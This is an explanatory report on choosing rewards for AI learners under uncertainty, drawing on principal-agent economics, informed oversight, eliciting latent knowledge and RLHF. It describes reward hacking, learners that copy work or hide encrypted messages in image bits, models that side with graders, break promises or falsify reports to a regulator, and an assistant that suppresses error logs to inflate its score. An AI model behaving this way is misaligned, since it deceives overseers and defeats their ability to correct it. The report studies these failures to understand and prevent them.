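# Choosing rewards for a learning agent under uncertainty about the world and about what people want

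## The problem: setting rewards without knowing the world or the goal for certain

Reinforcement learning trains software with a numerical score called the *reward*. After the software acts, it receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts it so that actions that earn high rewards become more common. Somebody has to decide what earns how much, and people get this wrong even in small tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which the AI company OpenAI rewarded a program with the game's own points. The program scored highly by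 circling the targets and never finished the race.

The designers in those stories knew what they wanted but wrote down something else. Matters are worse when the designer doesn't know what to write down, because it is unsure what an action will lead to or how people would feel about the outcome. In this report, the *reward-setter* is the person or system that chooses the rewards, and the *learner* is the agent that trains on them or acts to obtain them. The problem is to choose rewards so that the learner, which may know more than the reward-setter, gets the most reward by doing what people want.

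A *policy* is a rule for what the learner does in every situation. A *world model* is a hypothesis about how actions lead to outcomes, and a *desirability function* is a hypothesis about how good each outcome is for the people concerned. There is good reason to keep these hypotheses separate. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that an observer with unlimited data can learn how the world responds to actions, but cannot learn the goal without some further assumption about how goals show up in behaviour.

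The reward-setter's *posterior* is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses after taking its evidence into account. For example, a reward-setter might start by giving each of two pump designs, X and Y, an even chance of working. X passes a bench test that 70 per cent of working pumps and 30 per cent of faulty ones pass, which raises the probability that X works to 0.7. Y passes a weaker test, which 60 per cent of working pumps and 40 per cent of faulty ones pass, so the probability that Y works rises only to 0.6.

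### The formal problem

Let $m$ be a world model, $u$ a desirability function, and $p(m,u)$ the probability that the reward-setter's posterior gives to the pair. The posterior covers pairs because the same evidence often bears on both the world and people's desires. Someone who takes the stairs may like exercise or believe the lift is broken, and an observer who revises the probability of one explanation should also revise the probability of the other.

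The reward-setter moves first and fixes a reward rule $r$, which turns whatever it can observe into a number. The learner has its own probabilities over world models, $q(m)$, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_m q(m)\, R_m(\pi)$$

Here $R_m(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if world model $m$ were true. The reward-setter cares about the desirability of what happens, and so looks for the rule that solves

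$$\max_{r} \sum_{m,u} p(m,u)\, U_{m,u}(\pi_r)$$

where $U_{m,u}(\pi)$ is the average desirability, as $u$ measures it, of following $\pi$ in world $m$. The reward rule enters this second formula only through the policy that the learner picks in response.

A reward-setter seldom knows the learner's beliefs $q$, so a fuller version would average over the possible beliefs as well. These beliefs tend to track the truth. For example, a learner that has studied the pumps is more likely to believe that X fails if X does fail. If $q$ were unrelated to the truth, there would be little point in leaving the choice to the learner, because the reward-setter could work out the best policy from its own posterior and reward only that.

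Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies choosing rewards with mechanism design for a single agent. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour somebody wants and works back to rules that would produce it. Here, the designer commits to a reward function, and the learner's optimal policy is its best response. *Reward hacking*, in which a learner collects high reward by unwanted means, is then a failure of incentive compatibility.

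The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced that notion in 1972. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) illustrates it with a piano. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both named their true values, the piano would change hands exactly when Peter values it more. But Erika gains by asking for slightly more than her value, since she loses only sales that were worth almost nothing to her and gets a better price on the rest. Peter gains by bidding slightly less than his value for the same reason. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their bids rise in a straight line with value, they can at best trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by a quarter or more.

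What the reward-setter wants from a learner may be any policy, not only an honest report. A reward is *incentive-compatible* if the wanted policy $\pi^*$ satisfies, for every alternative $\pi$,

$$\sum_m q(m)\, R_m(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \sum_m q(m)\, R_m(\pi)$$

The weights in this inequality are the learner's probabilities, not the reward-setter's. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, give the condition one action at a time: in a given state, the target action must be worth at least as much to the agent as any other, according to the agent's own model. This allows ties, which they resolve in favour of the reward-setter, whom they call the principal. Garrido-Merchán also gives a pessimistic convention that resolves ties against whoever moved first. A careful reward-setter would make the target action worth more to the agent than any other by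 some margin.

### A fair estimate that selects the wrong design

Suppose a working pump is worth 1 and a broken one 0. The learner proposes one of two designs, X or Y, and its reward is the reward-setter's estimate of the probability that the design works, which is 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. The learner has run a better test and knows that X fails and Y works. It still proposes X, because the reward for X is 0.1 higher, and the reward-setter gets a broken pump instead of the working one it wanted.

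In the example, the reward-setter's probabilities are right for its evidence, and the learner maximizes its reward. But the reward does not depend on what the learner knows, so the learner proposes X whatever it finds out. The reward-setter gets X every time and can expect 0.7. If the two pumps succeed or fail independently, a fully informed learner that proposed a working design whenever there was one would deliver 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. The difference of 0.18 is the probability that X fails and Y works. Rewarding by best estimate is safe only when the estimate is what Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls "efficient" relative to the learner, meaning roughly that the learner cannot foresee the estimate's errors.

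Economists have found the same pattern among people. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm relies on subjective evaluation. A blog post, *Why Yes Men*, sets out the model. A boss wants to know some number and already has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has reason to report what the boss probably thinks. According to Prendergast, a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, even though it needs them to exert effort.

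The pattern can arise without payment. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who knows more about several projects than the principal and shares the principal's preferences, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the principal could gain by turning every project down. The adviser leans towards the project that looks better, even when both the adviser and the principal would be better off with another. A learner could have almost the right goals and still propose X.

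### Paying for results

An obvious fix is to build the proposed pump and give a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. The learner then expects 0 from X and 1 from Y, so it proposes Y. This also works for a learner that is only partly informed. If it thinks X has a 0.4 probability of working and Y has a 0.5 probability, it proposes Y, because its expected reward for a design equals the probability it assigns to that design working. The reward-setter only needs to know enough about pumps to tell a working one from a broken one.

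Rewarding an agent for its results requires people to see those results in time and agree on their worth, which is often impossible. The result may be hidden. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so a reward for good footage also rewards tampering. The result may also come too late. If a decision plays out over forty years, training cannot wait for the outcome, and the reward-setter has to base the reward on a forecast instead. Finally, people may see the result and disagree about its worth, as they might with a pump that works but keeps the neighbours awake.

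Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect these obstacles to an old topic in law and economics. A *contract* is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the agent's pay for each observable outcome, and a complete one would cover every action and every state of the world. Real contracts are never complete, because the parties fail to think of some circumstances, find others too costly to write down, and leave out what nobody could verify. For example, a promise of $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pairing of input and output.

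It is also not always wise to reward only the visible part of a result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economics of incentives, in which a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may serve the school better. Similarly, rewarding an agent for the pump's flow rate could lead it to neglect the pump's safety.

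### Three things the reward-setter may not know

Whether X works is a question about the world, and a good enough test will settle it.

The reward-setter could run a loud pump with a strong flow and a quiet one with a weak flow for a year, learn everything about their noise and flow, and still not know which is more desirable. Evidence about desirability has to come from people, and the reward-setter has to assume something about how their words and choices relate to what they want. That assumption can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches a person order coffee each morning and learns to correct apparent mistakes. The person usually likes rich drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model leaves out the budget, so the robot treats the lighter orders as mistakes and ends up making only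 rich drinks.

The learner's beliefs are a third unknown, and they would matter even to a reward-setter who was certain about the world and the goal. Suppose the reward-setter knows that Y works and X does not, but can pay only for working pumps. The learner wrongly gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.2. If the pay is the same for any working pump, the learner will propose X. To get Y, the reward-setter has to offer more than 4.5 times as much for a working Y as for a working X, since 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If the learner gave Y only 0.1, the multiple would be 9. The right reward therefore depends on the learner's probabilities, which the reward-setter may have to guess. Yılmaz and colleagues study a principal who knows how the world works, keeps a posterior over a finite list of models the agent might hold, and has to respect the usual limits on what a contract may pay.

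The three unknowns are hard to tell apart from the learner's proposals alone. A learner may make a strange proposal because it knows something about pumps that the reward-setter does not, because it believes something false about them, or because the reward left out something people want.

### How a learner differs from an employee

Economists call the general subject the principal–agent problem. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes its two main classes. In *adverse selection* the principal cannot fully see what kind of agent it is dealing with, as when an employer is unsure of an applicant's skills. In *moral hazard* it cannot fully see what the agent does. Hyland's example is a cleaner whose client inspects the building only now and then. A cleaner who wants to save effort will clean when an inspection is near. The learner in the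 pump example has private knowledge, as the applicant does, but it lacks the cleaner's motive, because it saves no effort by proposing X and gains nothing from a broken pump.

Unlike employees, who bring their own desires to the job, an artificial learner in principle has the goal its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that misalignment in AI arises "entirely from the information asymmetry" between designer and learner. A designer who could describe the correct reward could install it. The counterpart in economics is to sell the project to the agent, who then keeps all the returns and so has every reason to decide well. This solution applies when the agent alone knows what the project costs, does not mind risk and has enough money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that for a machine, selling the project means handing over the true human utility function. A reward-setter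 with only a posterior over desirability functions cannot do this because it does not know the true function.

A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation supply the missing term. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once training has begun on a particular reward, any gap between that reward and what people value creates a conflict of interest between the system and its designer. This conflict can arise without selfishness or malice because, as Hadfield-Menell notes, the system does not observe the true goal and so cannot detect the gap.

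All of this assumes that the learner pursues its reward. The formula for $\pi_r$ has the learner find and follow the policy with the highest expected reward. Standard incentive theory similarly assumes that agents are rational, which Hyland regards as a useful idealisation but often a poor description of real agents. Trained software might miss the best policy, or it might acquire some other aim that was only correlated with reward during training. An incentive-compatible reward guarantees nothing about how such a learner will behave. The pump example needs only the weaker assumption that training makes highly rewarded proposals more frequent. A rule that gives a reward of 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y will then push the software towards X, whether or not it has anything like a desire for reward.

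## Rewarding by the overseer's best estimate

The most direct way to set a reward under uncertainty is to make it equal to the value the overseer expects the learner's output to have. In 2016 the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor described the main difficulty with this rule, which they called the *informed oversight* problem. In Taylor's version, on Arbital, a strong agent rewards a weak one for its output and wants the weak agent's best effort, but being stronger is not enough to get it.

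The problem affects any plan to train AI systems on human approval. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues connect it with Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which take the actions a person would rate highly after time to think. These agents can be no better than the ratings they are trained on.

### When the estimate is the right reward

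Let $U(y)$ be the desirability of an output $y$. Neither side knows it for certain. Let $I_S$ be everything the reward-setter knows when it pays, and $I_L$ everything the learner knows when it chooses. The reward is the reward-setter's posterior average:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,U(y)\mid I_S\,] = \sum_{m,u} p(m,u)\,U_{m,u}(y)$$

The learner may not know in advance what this estimate will be, so it ranks outputs by the estimate it expects on average:

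$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\mid I_L\,] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(y)\mid I_S\,]\;\big|\;I_L\,\big]$$

Now suppose that both sides started from the same prior probabilities, and that the reward-setter knows everything the learner knows and perhaps more. The law of iterated expectations then applies. Someone with less information expects a better-informed estimate to equal their own on average, because if they expected it to come out higher, they would already have a reason to raise their own. The right-hand side therefore shrinks to

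$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\mid I_L\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,U(y)\mid I_L\,]$$

and the output with the highest expected reward is the one the learner itself thinks most desirable. The reward is incentive-compatible.

For example, suppose the reward-setter and the learner both give pump X a 0.4 probability of working and pump Y a 0.5 probability. Before setting the reward, the reward-setter will run the earlier bench test, which 70 per cent of working pumps and 30 per cent of faulty ones pass. If the learner proposes X, the reward will be about 0.61 after a pass and 0.22 after a fail. X has a 0.46 chance of passing, so the learner expects 0.40 on average. The same calculation for Y gives 0.50. The test makes the reward less predictable but doesn't change its average, so the learner still proposes Y.

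The proof fails if the learner knows something the reward-setter doesn't. In the extreme case, the learner also knows everything the reward-setter knows, so it can work out $r(y)$ in advance. Its expected reward is then $\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid I_S]$, which doesn't depend on its extra knowledge. This happened when the learner proposed a pump it knew to be broken. If each side knows something the other doesn't, the learner maximizes its forecast of the reward-setter's estimate, which can differ from its own estimate of $U(y)$.

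The proof also fails when the priors differ, even if nobody has private evidence. Suppose the reward-setter starts at 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y, while the learner starts at 0.5 for X and 0.7 for Y. With the same bench test, the learner expects X to earn 0.77 and Y to earn 0.53, so it proposes X even though it thinks Y is the better pump.

Complete knowledge is more than the reward-setter strictly needs. It is enough that the learner expects the same error for every output:

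$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)-U(y)\mid I_L\,] = c \quad\text{for all } y$$

A reward-setter that overrates everything by 0.1 does no harm, since the ranking stays the same.

### Why a cleverer reward-setter can still fail

The derivation also assumes that the reward-setter has worked out everything that follows from its evidence. No real reward-setter has, and even a weak learner may have worked out something that a strong reward-setter has not. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person judging it, it could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The person would recognize the copying at once if they saw the two books side by side, but they would first have to find the original.

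Arbital has cleaner examples. In one, the learner solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits part of its solution. The partly filled grid is good if somebody could complete it correctly. The reward-setter can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will not match the learner's grid, so it cannot tell whether the grid is good.

Another example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and there is no practical way to recover the input from the string. Call the function $O$, and suppose a string is good if it equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, meaning that the input began with 111. The learner can pick any $x$ and instantly compute a good string, but the reward-setter sees 256 bits that look random.

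The reward-setter can solve both problems by asking for a justification. The learner can attach the full Sudoku solution, or the $x$ it started from, and the reward-setter can check either one quickly. If only outputs with a valid justification earn reward, the learner does best by producing good outputs and showing why they are good.

In the reverse of the second task, a string is good if it does *not* equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest learner would draw a string at random, but could not prove that it had. If a string is bad, revealing $x$ would prove it, but only the learner that cheated knows $x$. The same problem arises with a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the learner is supposed to leave the lowest-order bits of the image random, but could use them to send an encrypted message to a third party. Without the third party's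 private key, the reward-setter cannot distinguish the message from noise, however clever it is.

The reward-setter then has to give clean and contaminated pictures the same score. Unlike the estimates for the two pumps, this reward doesn't push the learner towards the bad output, but it doesn't push it away either. The learner's choice will depend on something else, such as which output is easier to produce. Copying a good novel, for example, is easier than writing one. In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano expects realistic cases to have plenty of arguments on both sides, and so expects the hard part to be getting the learner to supply the arguments against its own output.

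### Looking at the learner's reasoning

One repair is to show the reward-setter the learner's reasoning as well as its output, so that it can use everything the learner used, as the proof requires. The person who judges the novel would then see the system look up the book it copied. Arbital objects that the reward-setter would have to understand how the learner's mind works, and that a solution less dependent on the details of a particular design would be preferable.

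Current language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which seems to make this easier, but a model can leave out the part that matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader. These included episodes where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

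A reward-setter could also refuse to reward any action it doesn't understand. That would rule out many of the actions it wanted a knowledgeable learner for, since some actions are good for reasons that are hard to find. Every action also has some consequences that the reward-setter doesn't understand, so it is unclear which actions it would still reward.

### Paying for a report beside the action

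Christiano suggested that the learner produce both an action and a report that helps the reward-setter judge the action. If the action is writing a novel, the report might list the works the novel borrows from. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders describes the reward as the sum of the reward-setter's evaluation of the action and a measure of how informative the report is. The two parts conflict whenever an informative report would lower the evaluation.

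An example with invented numbers shows how badly they can conflict. Suppose an original story earns 0.6 and gives the learner nothing to disclose. A copied story earns 0.8 if the reward-setter doesn't notice the copying, and 0.1 if the learner reports it. If the report itself earns a reward of $b$, copying and reporting it earns $0.1+b$ in total. The learner then copies without reporting it when $b$ is below 0.7, and copies and reports it when $b$ is above 0.7, so no value of $b$ makes it write an original story.

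Christiano warned of the second outcome in his comment on Arbital. An agent that both picks the action and earns money for information about it has a reason to pick actions with a lot to reveal. Taylor and colleagues also ask what form the report should take. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and nobody knows what form would be open-ended enough to expose an offence that the reward-setter hasn't thought of.

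Saunders proposes spreading the process over time. The reward-setter evaluates each action before reading the attached report but after reading all earlier ones, and it rewards a report only for new information. The first time the learner copies a story and explains its method, it receives the full $0.8+b$. After that, the reward-setter recognizes the method and gives 0.1 for the story and nothing for the report, so an original story, which earns 0.6, becomes the best choice. Because each action is a separate episode, the learner gains nothing by saving an explanation for later.

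For this to work, an explanation of one bad action must help the reward-setter recognize others like it. Revealing one encrypted message may not help the reward-setter spot the next. Saunders also expects training to be harder, because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. A learner may also be able to deceive for some time before it can explain the deception well, and until then nobody would know that anything was wrong.

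OpenAI has tried a related method it calls *confessions*. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, which is rewarded only for honesty. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), say that a model that behaved badly keeps its reward for the main task even if it confesses. In the story example, the learner would no longer lose 0.7 by confessing. Even a small chance that the judge of the confession would catch a lie should then make honesty the better choice. But copying still earns 0.8 and writing earns 0.6. People would learn about the copying from the confession, but they would have to change the main reward to give the learner a reason to stop.

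### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, adapts an old principle of Jeremy Bentham's, that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. The reward-setter needs only a check that has some chance of exposing a bad output. Suppose a library holds 10,000 books, and the reward-setter compares each story with ten of them, chosen at random. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the book that the learner copied, so it sets the penalty at 1,000. A copied story that would otherwise earn 0.8 now has an expected reward of

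$$0.999\times 0.8 - 0.001\times 1000 \approx -0.20$$

and the learner does better to write an original one for 0.6.

The penalty also falls on learners that are merely unsure whether their essays resemble an existing book. A learner that has not read the whole library might write an essay that resembles one by accident. If an essay resembles ten books, the check is ten times as likely to expose it, and the expected penalty is ten times as large. Saunders observes that a learner might therefore choose to analyse an obscure blog post over a work of Shakespeare, even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It would also favour outputs whose faults, if any, are especially hard to detect.

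In harder cases the penalty becomes absurdly large. To catch a bad string in the reversed one-way task, the reward-setter could guess $x$ at random. If $x$ has 128 bits, the guess succeeds about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts, so the penalty has to be about that large. No learner would ever encounter such a penalty in training. Saunders assumes that the learner correctly understands the reward rule without having to learn it from experience. One suggestion in the forum discussion of *Improbable Oversight* was to show the learner made-up examples of plagiarism with their penalties. The reply was that these examples could equally teach the learner that only those methods of plagiarism are penalized.

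### Rewarding randomness

In the reversed one-way task, a truly random string is almost certain to be good. That suggests paying the learner to be random. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes to score the whole probability distribution $d$ from which the learner draws its outputs. One way to write the score is

$$F(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}[\,r(y)\,] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,b)$$

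where $b$ is a reference distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $d$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. The best distribution gives each output a probability proportional to $b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. If $b$ treats all outputs alike, then outputs that look equally good become equally likely, and the learner can no longer single out the bad ones among them. With a 128-bit $x$ and 256-bit strings, at most one string in $3\times10^{38}$ is bad, and a learner that followed the best distribution would practically never produce one.

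Training the learner to follow it requires measuring how random the learner is. But a learner can cheat by drawing a random $x$ and submitting $O(111x)$, which uses only 128 bits of randomness but looks just like 256 random bits. A reply to the proposal points out that a model that estimates how random the outputs are will fail because, like the reward-setter, it cannot distinguish good strings from bad ones and so cannot mark the bad ones down.

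Another reply shows that even the perfect optimum can be bad. Good plans are often tightly constrained, whereas a plan with one subtle bug may leave the other steps free to vary. If there are 99 such flawed plans for every good one and they all look equally good, a learner that picks uniformly at random will pick a bad plan 99 per cent of the time. Arbital concludes that rewards for randomness do not generalize well beyond problems like the reversed one-way task.

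### An impossibility theorem

None of these repairs works in general, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of methods cannot guarantee success. They consider a learner that answers questions, some about facts its developers cannot observe. They represent this as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and rewards and whose arrows show what influences what. A fact that the developers do not observe is *latent* for them, and the reward cannot depend on it directly.

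An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the learner thinks most likely. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. If the referee earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review later confirms, the best strategy is still to call what seems most likely. So rewarding truthful answers also rewards honesty, provided that the reward-setter can recognize the truth.

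Usually it has to go by its own best guess. Let $o$ be what the learner observes, $Y$ the true answer and $E$ the evaluator's best guess at it. The learner earns 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. Its best answer and its honest answer are then

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o), \qquad y_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)$$

Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if these two answers differ somewhere in the training data. Suppose the learner is 90 per cent sure that a piece of code is faulty, but the human reviewer usually misses this kind of fault, so there is an 80 per cent chance the reviewer will call the code correct. The learner's expected reward is then 0.8 for answering "correct" and only 0.2 for answering "faulty".

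Random mistakes are less harmful. If the reviewer gets one verdict in five wrong, regardless of the code, the chance of the verdict "faulty" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The honest answer still has the highest expected reward.

The first theorem concerns *robustly capable* learners, which choose an optimal policy however the circumstances shift. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such learner is dishonest. It becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts what the evaluator will think and answers accordingly. The two formulas already give most of the proof. The remaining step is to show that the learner doesn't believe its own answer. For this, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that adapts well enough to every shift must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The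 learner therefore knows that the code is probably faulty, even though it calls it correct.

The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, telling the truth and matching the evaluator require exactly the same answers, so a learner with either goal earns full reward. A training method that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour one learner over another that performs equally well, may therefore produce either one. Their answers would differ later, perhaps when people ask about code that is too subtle for them to check. This result is weaker than the first because it shows that training could produce the simulator, but not how likely that is.

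Several of the assumptions are simplifications that favour the reward-setter, so dropping them would hardly rescue it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and merely lacks some observations, which they call overly optimistic. They also assume that the learner and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the learner thinks in terms that people lack, it becomes unclear what an honest answer to their questions would even be. Other assumptions limit the scope of the result. The questions must be about the values of variables, and the learner gives a single best guess. (A learner that reports probabilities raises the separate subject of payment for forecasts.)

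The first theorem also requires that the best policy vary with the circumstances and that the learner's answers affect the world only through the reward. Later work by other researchers partly relaxes the second condition. The second theorem needs neither condition, because its proof requires only that a capable evaluation simulator could exist.

The remaining assumption is that training is indifferent between solutions that earn the same reward. Real training methods do favour some of these solutions over others. If honesty were easier to learn than a model of the evaluator's errors, training might usually produce honest learners, though this wouldn't be guaranteed. Developers could also stop relying on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for interpreting a system's internal workings might provide feedback on its beliefs. This would return to the first repair, which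 was to look at the learner's reasoning.

### Do trained models follow the grader?

Whether real training tends to produce learners that follow the evaluator is an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a case of a model following the evaluator. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

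Single cases like this prove little, partly because a capable model may suspect it is being tested and change its behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training. They trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, papers and internal memos, that stated as fact what the grader rewarded. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information.

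If a model hears that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader $G$ wanted some feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how often each copy's output showed the feature, and took the difference:

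$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which $f$ appears, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The first features were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law, the models' choices changed little.

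In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

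In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty earned reward, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one style test, the average gap in the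 grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi adopted cheating less strongly than gpt-oss-120b.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, even against its developers' wishes. They are less direct evidence for the evaluation simulator, because the grader and the leadership disagreed about what was desirable rather than about a hidden fact. The evidence on continued training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the synthetic documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

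Højmark and colleagues doubt that more training would remove the tendency. When a model has learned to pursue the wrong thing, developers usually add training cases in which pursuing it leads to a low score. But a model that pursues its grader's approval will work out what the grader wants in each new case and provide it, so it will keep scoring well and the added cases won't correct it.

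## When the learner can change what the reward-setter believes

A learner can raise its reward by changing the reward-setter's estimate as well as by predicting it. For example, the learner may control what goes into the log from which the reward-setter judges its work, or whom the reward-setter asks while still finding out what people want. The posterior used to set the reward then depends partly on the learner's actions.

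### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

AI companies train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the learner's reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF when the people see only part of what the learner did.

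Let $s$ be everything that happened and $G(s)$ its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and gives a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$ to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind it. The apparent value of $s$ is the average

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s'\mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The evaluator tends to prefer the observation with the higher apparent value, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Given enough of these choices, the reward model recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The learner then maximizes the average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, although the evaluator cares about the average true value, $J(\pi)$.

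In one example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the assistant is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have stopped after installing the drivers.

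Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. The assistant's options then compare as follows.

| Policy | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

A log that doesn't mention CUDA has an apparent value of −2, halfway between 1 for stopping early and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure has a value of −4, so training favours hiding the errors. This would change if the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, and in simulations the trained policy switched at exactly that point.

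To define what went wrong, Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into an overestimate and an underestimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy. A policy $\pi$ shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to the truly best policy $\pi^*$, if

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

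Hiding the errors raises the evaluator's average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.

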